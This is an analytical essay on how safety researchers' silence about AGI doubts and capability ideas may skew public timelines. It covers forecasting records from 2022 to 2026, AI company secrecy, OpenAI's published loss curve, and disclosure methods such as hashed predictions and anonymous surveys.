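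When Sotala asked his question two months later, one reply linked to this essay and pointed out that people can discuss mistaken reasons for short timelines without revealing capabilities ideas. This was the best answer he received, but showing that an argument is bad doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Benson-Tilsen also wrote that he saw "a fair number of specific 'blockers'" on the way to AGI, but he did not list them or say why.

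He worried mainly that if everyone thinks AGI will probably come within ten years, every funder will pay for projects that help within ten years, and none will pay for projects that would help in thirty. He pointed out that this would be a mistake even if the consensus were correct, because each funder would pick from the top of the same list. People then stop proposing slow projects, and funders see no good ones to support.

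In July 2025 Benson-Tilsen debated Abram Demski, another safety researcher, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski gave roughly even odds that an AI able to improve itself rapidly and without limit would exist by 2029. He also admitted that for several years his timeline had depended heavily on whom he had spoken to last. His median estimate for superintelligence was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, and less than ten years away after he talked to Daniel Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau. If one conversation can change a specialist's estimate that much, it matters a great deal which people are willing to talk.

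Demski first argued that language models had risen from a primary-school pupil's level in 2018 to a graduate student's in 2024, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped near the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from human-written text. Demski agreed that this defeated his argument as stated. He then made the better argument that developers had already found ways past this limit, by training models on people's ratings of answers and later on problems whose answers a computer can check.

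Evidence also weakened Benson-Tilsen's claim that language models need vastly more data than people do. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers try to train models on about as much language as a person hears. With some design changes and repeated passes over the same text, they had matched GPT-2. This makes the need for huge amounts of data look less like a permanent defect, though it doesn't show that the method would work for a much stronger model.

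An audience member, Mateusz, compared the dispute to whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen could keep naming shortcomings and Demski remedies, but there would always be a shortcoming nobody had thought of. Demski replied that developers can try new AI designs as many times as they like when one fails, whereas a safety researcher who misses one problem in a superintelligence may not get a second chance.

The debate also illustrates Sotala's fear, since each time Benson-Tilsen named a weakness, Demski answered with a way to fix it. The harm was probably slight because these fixes were already public, but a new one would have done more harm.

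Many people who don't worry about speeding up AI publish lists of what it lacks, such as *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, Kirgis (2026) describes the persistent limitations of language models alongside their recent advances. A safety-minded researcher who keeps a similar list private is unlikely to be delaying anyone. Keeping it private could matter only if it contains an explanation that these public lists leave out.

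### Yudkowsky and the title of "AI 2027"

Eliezer Yudkowsky has withheld ideas because he thought they were dangerous, but he has also kept quiet because he expected nobody to listen. After he posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on 20 December 2025, a critic commented that he had attacked forecasts of AGI around 2050 but had rarely objected to very early ones.

The critic knew of one exception. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, Yudkowsky wrote that merely scaling it up would probably not produce AGI and that AGI would take "surprisingly" long. He gave no reasons. Even then, he said only that a child conceived that month might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which the critic took to mean a median estimate of late 2028.

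Yudkowsky answered that he had disliked the title of "AI 2027", a widely read 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. He thought its authors were giving up credibility for short-term attention by posing as prophets. He wrote that he had not complained because "I didn't expect that to have any effect." He also said he had been telling people for years to stop trading timelines as if they were star signs.

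Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, was surprised. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project, and Kokotajlo was fairly confident that they would have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected. Oliver Habryka, who had some influence on the project, said he would have been open to such arguments too. Yudkowsky recorded his silence as a possible error. He had some reason to be pessimistic, because he had once published a long critique of Cotra's forecast and believed it had roughly no effect on her employer.

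Yudkowsky's complaint was about the title and the pose, so this was not a withheld capability critique, but it did affect what people thought he believed. The critic argued that people reveal something about their timelines by which claims they choose to dispute, and had inferred Yudkowsky's timeline partly from the forecasts he didn't challenge. Yudkowsky said he had never meant to give a number, though if pressed he would call Cotra's estimate too long.

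Another participant in the same discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, remembered silence on the opposite side. In 2018 this person attended a confidential talk hosted by about two people close to Open Philanthropy, who wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. The hosts feared that if they spoke openly, others would decide that AI was important enough to get involved in without also seeing that it was dangerous. This is one person's recollection, and the participant could not name anyone. If it is accurate, people close to the same funder were privately considering that AGI might come soon while the public was reading that it was decades away, and counting only the silent sceptics would give a misleading picture of how the public record is skewed.

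### What happens to a doubt that other people can test

Sotala eventually published *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), which described simple tasks that the language models of the day failed. In one, he gave several models a sliding puzzle with six pieces and asked for the shortest solution. They made illegal moves, and pieces vanished and reappeared. One model answered 30 moves, although an online solver had found a solution in 15. Models told to ask one question at a time kept asking several. In a story about people who live for centuries, Claude kept giving a young character decades of experience.

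He thought the models were applying familiar patterns without taking the specific problem into account, and that AGI would need a new breakthrough. He had not solved his old dilemma, and he expected developers to fix these failures once they read about them, so he said in advance that success on the same tasks would not change his mind. He would change it if larger models once again learned to handle unfamiliar problems at the earlier rate.

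One reader tried the sliding puzzle by hand using only written text, as a language model must, and found a solution in 15 moves after repeatedly going back to correct mistakes. The same reader then gave the puzzle to a newer model, o3, which solved it by writing a search program.

Sotala had been about 70% confident that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, would not change the overall picture. Other commenters argued that developers had barely begun to scale up the training of these models. Sotala tried assuming they were right and asking how it could happen. He noticed that considering a question from the opposite side was itself a general-purpose way of reasoning, and he lowered his confidence to 30% at most. If he had shared his doubts only with a few friends, he and they might still have held them at 70%.

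In the same comments, Seth Herd described his own partial restraint. Two years earlier he had written that better memory would make language models much more capable, but he had been unsure how strongly to argue the point because he feared encouraging developers. By 2025 many developers were openly working on memory. His caution may have delayed them slightly or not at all, and it gave safety researchers less warning.

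Sceptics who state their views openly can be wrong. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports that, as late as 2020, some people in the field argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". Anyone can now see that they were mistaken. If they had kept this belief private, they could have dropped it unnoticed, and nobody would have learned that their way of thinking about language models was unreliable.

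Doubts published in 2025 are already being tested in the same way. Sotala expected models to keep scoring better in areas such as mathematics while producing few novel results. Byrnes expected them to struggle beyond existing human knowledge and to remain useful tools, like search engines, never becoming independent researchers. Anthropic's figures on how much of its own research AI now does are hard to reconcile with Byrnes's comparison to a search engine.

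The figures count against that part of Byrnes's case, but they don't refute his whole position. His test for AGI was an AI that could plan and found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help, and the figures provide little evidence about that. In a July 2026 addition to his essay, he still defended his argument about the next kind of AI. Benson-Tilsen also made predictions that readers can check. Asked in the comments on his 2023 essay what AI would not do soon, he named inventing many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting, doing insightful science on its own, and matching language models with 300 times less data. How close AI has come to each of these is debatable.

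Nobody can debate the reasons that sceptics kept private in 2023. Some sceptics may have had excellent reasons. Others probably predicted that language models would fail at something the models now do easily, and have had no reason to announce the mistake.

Selective disclosure could distort the record again when these researchers start talking. Suppose 40 researchers privately doubted language models in 2023, each for a different reason, and events have since refuted 30 of those reasons. If 60% of the researchers whose reasons survived now publish them, along with 10% of those whose reasons failed, readers will see six reasons that held up and three that didn't. They will conclude that the silent sceptics were right two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is a quarter.

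## What forecasters and governments missed, 2022 to 2026, and how much silence explains

Outsiders' forecasts are a good place to look for signs that silence has misled them about AI. Many of the predictions people made between 2022 and 2025 can now be checked against what happened.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included experts on particular threats and superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate about world events in earlier contests. Events have since settled 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

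| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. General pessimism about technology therefore doesn't explain their errors about AI.

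In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. When a leader promised something within six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

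Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but he still underestimated it. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 23% on a test of competitive programming. By the end of 2025 it had already scored 40% on FrontierMath and 53% on the programming test, and by September 2026 its FrontierMath score was 94%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

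The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

Forecasters did better on the economy. Most, including Todd, had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

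### Which silences could have caused this

Sotala and Byrnes withheld some of their reasons for doubting that language models would lead to AGI. If they and every other worried doubter had published those reasons in 2023, forecasters who found them convincing would have expected even less of AI. Most of the errors above would then have been larger, so the withheld doubts can't explain them.

Hidden reasons to expect fast progress could explain why forecasts were too low. If somebody knew in 2022 how to make language models much better at mathematics and told only a few friends, the tournament's participants would have set their probabilities too low through no fault of their own. Google published its paper on chain of thought in January 2022, before the tournament began, so that technique isn't an example.

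The December 2024 survey partly tests this explanation, because researchers could answer the question about mathematics with a year and reveal nothing useful to anyone building AI. If a large share of the field had privately held good reasons to expect a breakthrough, the median answer should have been early. It was 2054, which makes widespread hidden optimism very unlikely. The median is little evidence about small groups, since twenty well-informed people would barely move the median of a thousand.

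Ajeya Cotra is as likely as anyone to have heard what such a group was saying. She had funded and surveyed senior safety researchers, and she now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and grew out of Christiano's evaluation team. In January 2026 she published predictions for the year. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, by early March her forecast of how long a software task AI could complete looked clearly too low. She also concluded that AI had disproved her prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though that case turned out to be more ambiguous when she checked. One person's misses are weak evidence, and perhaps nobody told her anything. Still, if safety researchers were privately sharing good reasons to expect faster progress, those reasons did not prevent these misses.

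### Evidence that forecasters had and discounted

Todd mostly blames his overly slow forecasts on how he read evidence that was already public. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often placed his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024. After that, the best score on the research group's index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast as before. Hedging was reasonable with less than a year of the new trend to go on, but it made his forecasts too slow.

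Todd also made a more technical mistake. When scores rise steadily on a logarithmic scale, a move from 2% to 4% is the same size as a move from 10% to 20%, but he had been reading the trend as if the next step would be from 10% to 12%.

The AI 2027 scenario was published in April 2025, along with much of the reasoning behind it. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Even so, it projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had worked at OpenAI, so it was not purely an outsider's forecast. But readers did not need secret information to take its argument seriously.

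The heads of AI companies had also said publicly what they expected. The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of experts and superforecasters in June 2025, and the panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' public warnings. The panelists took care with their answers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers over the first three. They had a sensible reason to discount what the leaders said, because a chief executive who is raising money would predict rapid progress whether or not it was coming. The leaders could have answered that suspicion with internal results, but they mostly kept those private. Outsiders therefore had to judge the leaders' predictions without seeing the evidence, roughly as they would have to judge the claims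 of a researcher who kept their reasons secret.

### A short-run score is not a verdict on AGI

Forecasters who are right about next year's test scores do not seem to share any particular view of the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and how dangerous they thought AI, or anything else, would be by 2100.

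The panel's latest forecast of AGI also shows how different the two questions are. In April and May 2026, the panel considered a commercial AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it would come before 2039. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

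AI could win every mathematics prize and still fall short of this definition of AGI because there was one occupation it couldn't do. A forecaster who was decades too late about mathematics may therefore be about right about AGI, though it would be rash to assume so. People who have repeatedly underestimated AI ought to move their later forecasts earlier, but the record doesn't show how far.

The forecasting record also can't settle whether the private doubters were right. Byrnes expects language models to keep improving as tools and then stop short of superintelligence, and a good score on FrontierMath is compatible with that. Forecasts that come due within four years mostly test how fast progress is going, so they are a poor test of his remaining claim, which is about where progress ends.

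### What companies kept to themselves

When a company does reveal a result, forecasters respond. In late 2024, people were filling in a survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025 when OpenAI announced that o3, a model it had not yet released, had scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this already exceeded the median forecast of those who had answered before the announcement, with a year to go. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers, even though OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems, which was a reason for caution.

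Some of the gap comes only from a delay in measurement. When the 2026 panel opened on 20 April, the longest software tasks that AI had been shown to complete with 80% reliability were ones that take a human expert an hour and a half. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

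Companies can keep their methods private longer than their models' benchmark scores. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but gave few details of how it was trained. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed, working method of its own. Until then, forecasters could see that the models were better but had little basis for judging how much more the method would improve them. A commercial motive is enough to explain why OpenAI shared so little.

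Company secrecy can make AI progress look either slower or faster than it is. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to publish work that competitors could use, and also work that made its Gemini model look bad. Withholding the first kind of paper makes progress look slower, while withholding the second makes it look faster. One employee said that DeepMind had also blocked a safety paper, on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, because it might look like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers about security flaws.

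Employees' contracts can silence them too. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. OpenAI soon told former staff that it would not enforce the promise. A ban on criticism mainly hides bad news, such as doubts about a company's methods, so it would tend to make AGI look closer. Ordinary confidentiality clauses also hide good news, such as a training run that went better than expected. An outsider who knows only that an employee has signed an agreement therefore can't tell whether AGI is closer or further away than it looks.

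### OpenAI publishes its loss record

For years outsiders argued about whether pretraining had stalled. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The companies knew how well their own models predicted text but rarely disclosed it.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity, also called loss, of its models going back to GPT-3.5. It tested them on a sample of its own code that they had not trained on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words, looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of this figure over every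 token in the test, and a lower loss is better. If a model gave the right tokens in a two-token test probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04.

Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, knew that publishing this would help competitors. He wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that it gave them "a clearer picture of where we stand". He published anyway because he wanted AI companies to agree on shared safety limits, and he thought loss could be one of the measures they used.

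METR then calculated how fast the loss had been falling by fitting two straight lines to the data (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Until February 2026 loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Because loss is a logarithm, the old pace means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year (from 0.50 to 0.51, for example). At the new pace it rises by about 17% a year. Three years of progress at the earlier rate would take about five months at the later one.

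Outsiders had tried to measure pretraining progress without the companies' help. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. They found that by 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. But their largest runs used roughly a millionth of the computing power that outsiders estimate for GPT-4, and the researchers could not include anything the companies had kept private. The study also stops in 2025, just before OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly.

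OpenAI's silence about its loss record hid evidence that pretraining had stalled, and later hid evidence that it hadn't. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining had improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from what it did after pretraining, especially teaching models to reason. If OpenAI had published the record at the end of 2025, people who thought pretraining had stalled would have felt vindicated. A year later the same record, with a few more points on it, supported the opposite view.

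How much outsiders had missed is debatable. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that public information largely explains the jump. It was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed a problem and then quickly worked through a backlog of improvements. The fast decline should slow again once that backlog is used up if gw is right, but continue if AI is speeding up the research itself. The dozen or so data points are too few to show which explanation is correct.

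The numbers are also in doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. The company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the record may not correct for this. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the test, because the code in it is private.

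Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December that tries to explain why two public capability indexes show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's perplexity. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem. If the indexes are right, forecasters who followed only public test scores in 2026 didn't miss a sudden jump in ability, but they did miss a possible sign of one to come.

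Twelve days after OpenAI's release, Anthropic published its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said that laboratories rarely share this kind of data and that he was responding in kind. He added that loss does not reflect the later training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. In Grossman's market for apples, buyers think less of unlabelled boxes once one seller labels his honestly. Something a little like that may have happened here, since commentators had publicly called on Anthropic to match OpenAI.

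### What governments can see

Governments seldom publish forecasts of AI progress, so nobody can score them the way Todd scored everyone else. The nearest thing is the International AI Safety Report, governments' main scientific briefing on AI, which about thirty countries backed and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced o3's results that month. When governments received the report in January 2025, it included a note from Bengio saying that o3's results were significantly stronger than any earlier model's on several of the hardest tests.

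The report also described an information gap between AI companies and everyone else. Companies share little about their systems, especially before release, and give both commercial and safety reasons for this. Outsiders see the same mixture of reasons in the cases of Sutskever and Anthropic. A government can't tell the two reasons apart from the outside either.

Some governments have arranged access to companies' unreleased models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed) access to major new models before and after their release. Early access shortens the government's lag behind the companies' internal models. But while testers can learn what a finished model can do, they won't learn what the company's researchers expect from the next one, or why some of them think the whole approach will stall, unless somebody volunteers it.

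METR has had deeper access than that, and its experience suggests what a government could expect. In the autumn of 2026 it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and it could publish its main conclusions about risk freely. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

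Anthropic described the removed material as confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A safety-minded researcher and a lawyer protecting trade secrets before a share sale would both give that reason.

METR has the role of Carol in the 2019 argument, the trusted go-between who sees the secret and tells others how much it matters. The arrangement worked to the extent that the public got a conclusion from someone other than Anthropic. But METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Legislators would therefore probably be wrong to assume that the companies know exactly where AI is going and are just refusing to say.

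### Doubts that were never hidden

In 2025 an outsider could easily find people who doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. That March the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely.

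The respondents came from AI research in general, where many people don't fear a catastrophe and have no safety reason to keep quiet, so their answers don't show that a silent majority both doubted scaling and worried about catastrophe. The question also gave no date, and the answer depended on what counts as a current approach. Companies have since added much new training on top of larger models, so if AGI arrives, three quarters of the respondents could still say that scaling alone did not produce it.

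Several of the best-known skeptics of AI progress constantly voice their doubts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued for years that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and has dismissed fears that AI will destroy humanity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who think AI will change the world at the pace of earlier technologies, contrast their view with AI 2027. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called their original essay the most influential thing either of them had done. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, correctly predicted that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

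Forecasters heard plenty of doubt, which may have contributed to their errors, but they seldom heard it from people who were also afraid. The example of the hypothetical hundred researchers has the same pattern, with doubters looking more relaxed than they are. The pattern would also appear if worried doubters were rare, as Byrnes thought.

### How someone could measure speaking rates

Telling these possibilities apart would require knowing how many safety-minded researchers hold a view and how many of those have stated it in public. The 2022 tournament, the standing panel, the AAAI survey and Cotra's 2023 survey did not measure this, so any claim about how badly the public record undercounts worried doubters is a guess.

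The measurement would not be especially difficult. Investigators could start with a list of names, such as everyone who has published on AI safety or worked at a safety organisation in the past five years. They would read each person's papers, posts and interviews and record whether the person had publicly said that they expected current methods to reach AGI, or that they doubted it. Separately, they would ask a random sample of the list for their private views, without asking for reasons that an AI developer could use.

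Suppose the list has 500 names and 40 of those people have expressed doubt in public. If 40% of the 200 people in the random sample say privately that they doubt it, the list contains about 200 doubters, and their speaking rate is 40/200, or 20%. Sampling error alone would put that rate between 17% and 24%. The investigators would repeat the calculation for believers. If 60 of an estimated 150 believers had spoken, their rate would be 40%, twice the doubters' rate. The visible ratio of doubters to believers would then be half the true ratio.

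Employees who have signed confidentiality agreements could take part more safely because nobody would have to link an individual's private answer to a public statement. For sensitive questions, such as whether someone has withheld a reason because it might help a builder, the survey could add a coin toss. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't reveal that person's true answer. If 65% of people answer "yes", about 50 points of that come from the coin and 15 from the half who answered truthfully, so the real share is about 30%. The coin toss roughly doubles the margin of error, to about 13 points either way with 200 people.

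The survey should also ask why people have kept quiet. They may fear speeding up AI, be bound by a contract, or not bother to write their ideas down. Each reason leaves the same gap in the public record, but different things would persuade these people to talk.

The main weakness is non-response. If secretive researchers ignore both surveys and journalists, the estimate of hidden doubters will be too low and the estimated speaking rate too high. Even Cotra got no answer from more than a third of the people she wrote to. Investigators could reduce the problem by trying much harder to reach a small random sample of non-respondents, through colleagues those people trust, and checking whether the late answers differ from the early ones.

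## Ways to inform the public without giving the idea away

A researcher who won't publish an idea can still publish a forecast and withhold some of the reasons, or say that bottlenecks exist without naming them. Readers then have to trust the researcher. Other methods supply some evidence, but most reveal a little more about the idea or require readers to trust someone else as well.

### Hashed predictions

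A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

Suppose a researcher has an argument for why some way of building AI will stall. The researcher writes it down, adds a long string of random characters, computes the cryptographic fingerprint of the result, and posts only the fingerprint somewhere with a reliable date. Years later, the researcher publishes the text and the random characters, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that nothing has changed. Without the random characters, a reader could guess a short text such as "AGI will arrive in 2031" by computing the fingerprint of that sentence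 for every year this century and seeing which one matched.

Scientists once did something similar with anagrams. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as the scrambled letters of a Latin sentence, and revealed the sentence two years later. Galileo sent Johannes Kepler a scrambled announcement about Saturn, which Kepler wrongly unscrambled as one about the moons of Mars.

Until the researcher reveals the text, outsiders learn from its published fingerprint only that somebody wrote something by a certain date. Afterwards, they can confirm that the researcher had the argument by then and did not improve it later, provided they know exactly which file the fingerprint belongs to. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) published fingerprints of two secret designs in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. The fingerprints changed in the paper's second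 version, although the designs had not, because the team computed them from a different form of the same data.

The main weakness of hashed predictions is that the author chooses which ones to open. Suppose someone makes ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin and posts a separate fingerprint of each. On average, five come true, and the author opens only those. A reader who sees five correct predictions will calculate that a guesser had a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right, but someone guessing ten times gets at least five right 62% of the time. An author can even guarantee a perfect score on five yes-or-no questions by posting a fingerprint of each of the 32 possible sets of answers and opening only the correct one.

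A numbered public list prevents an author from opening only the correct predictions. The author announces that there are ten sealed predictions, promises to open them all by a fixed date, and agrees that any left unopened will count as wrong. Readers would then see that the coin-tosser got five out of ten right. The author could still keep a second list under another name, so the list should carry a real name and appear where colleagues will notice it.

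If an idea is still dangerous on the fixed date, a safety-minded researcher must either publish it anyway or let a correct prediction be counted as wrong. The researcher can avoid this if someone trustworthy reads the text in private and says whether the prediction was right.

### Showing the idea to one trusted reader

In a forum discussion of MIRI's secrecy, one participant argued that outsiders should give almost no weight to a researcher's claim to have secrets that could produce AGI without evidence for it. Many people in AI make this claim, and some of them have done impressive work, but nothing close to what the claim would require. The participant suggested that a researcher could demonstrate what the idea can do, let a third party evaluate it, or do public work that is impressive in the same way the secret is supposed to be. Another participant thought it could be reasonable to pay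 people to work on ideas they can't share, as long as nobody felt obliged to accept conclusions that rest on the hidden work.

A claim to have a decent reason for doubting language models deserves more weight than a claim to know how to build AGI. Plenty of people have such a reason, but so few could know how to build AGI that a claim to know deserves almost no weight.

If a third party evaluates the idea, outsiders learn that person's verdict while the idea stays hidden. But a researcher can keep asking new readers until one is impressed. If a worthless idea has a one-in-five chance of impressing any given reader, and five people read it independently, the chance that at least one endorses it is 67%. As with hashed predictions, the remedy is for the researcher to name the readers beforehand and for every reader to publish a verdict, favorable or not.

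A verdict is also more useful if it includes a number. A forecaster can do more with "I put the chance that this method leads to AGI at 50% before reading it and 35% afterwards" than with "This is a serious argument", which could mean almost anything. Readers should also say what they could not check, as METR did when Anthropic removed evidence from its assessment.

### Anonymous surveys and confidential briefings

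An anonymous survey can show how many researchers have similar doubts, which one reader's verdict can't. If the organisers publish only the totals, outsiders learn how opinion is distributed, but not who holds which view or why.

Aggregate results can still reveal one person's answer when the group is small. Suppose five researchers report an average of ten years until AGI. A sixth joins, and the organisers publish a new average of 12 years. The six answers must add up to 72 and the first five to 50, so the newcomer said 22. Organisers can avoid this by publishing broad ranges and not updating the results each time somebody joins.

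A survey's questions can also give ideas away. If 70% of secretive experts choose the same item from a list of what present systems lack, developers learn where to look, even though no individual has revealed an idea. Asking whether and when a method will succeed is safer, but outsiders may read too much into a lopsided result if many respondents heard the same argument from the same person.

A researcher can also tell a government in confidence. In March 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch estimated how much of the rare isotope uranium-235 a bomb would need. They sent their memorandum through military channels instead of publishing it, and it led Britain to study whether a bomb was feasible. This was an effective way to warn the people who could act, but the public learned nothing, and the study's report still reached Moscow.

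Officials who receive such a briefing may be misled because they hear only from researchers who chose to approach them, and critics can't correct an argument they don't know about. The researcher must also be willing to let the government have the idea. Frisch and Peierls were willing because they wanted Britain to be able to build the bomb, but someone who wants nobody to build AGI may not trust any government with a way to do it.

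### Quantum attacks on encryption

Cryptographers recently tested a more sophisticated method. Bitcoin and many other systems rely on elliptic curve cryptography, in which ordinary computers can't practically work out the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do so using Shor's algorithm, but nobody has built one that large. Researchers publish estimates of how large it would have to be so that people know how urgently they need to replace the encryption.

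In late 2025 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, warned in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that experts would at some point stop publishing these estimates to avoid helping adversaries. He added that "for all we know, that point may have been passed already," and compared the situation to that of Frisch and Peierls. One of his readers asked how an organisation able to build such a computer could fail to work out how to use it.

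Aaronson soon became less sure that secrecy was wise. In early 2026 researchers in Sydney published a much lower estimate of the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA, another widely used system. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson recounts asking whether people should still publish such work. The cryptographer Nadia Heninger told him that her field had argued about this for decades and strongly favoured publishing after a delay, often of 90 days. Her arguments moved him towards disclosure.

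On 31 March 2026 Google announced its own estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break elliptic-curve cryptography. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and because physical qubits make many errors, engineers combine hundreds of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. The slowest steps are operations called Toffoli gates. Google had one design that needed at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another that needed 1,450 and 70 million. The earlier design with the fewest gates needed about 200 million, and roughly twice as many qubits. Google calculated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a private key in about nine minutes if it did half the work in advance. A Bitcoin payment takes about ten minutes on average to enter the permanent record, so a thief might be able to intercept one.

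Google did not publish the designs, which are called circuits. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explained that the company had consulted the US government and wanted to avoid giving criminals a roadmap. But if people thought an attack would require more resources than it really would, they might put off replacing their encryption. An estimate without evidence could also cause panic among cryptocurrency owners. Google therefore needed to convince people that the circuits existed without revealing the designs.

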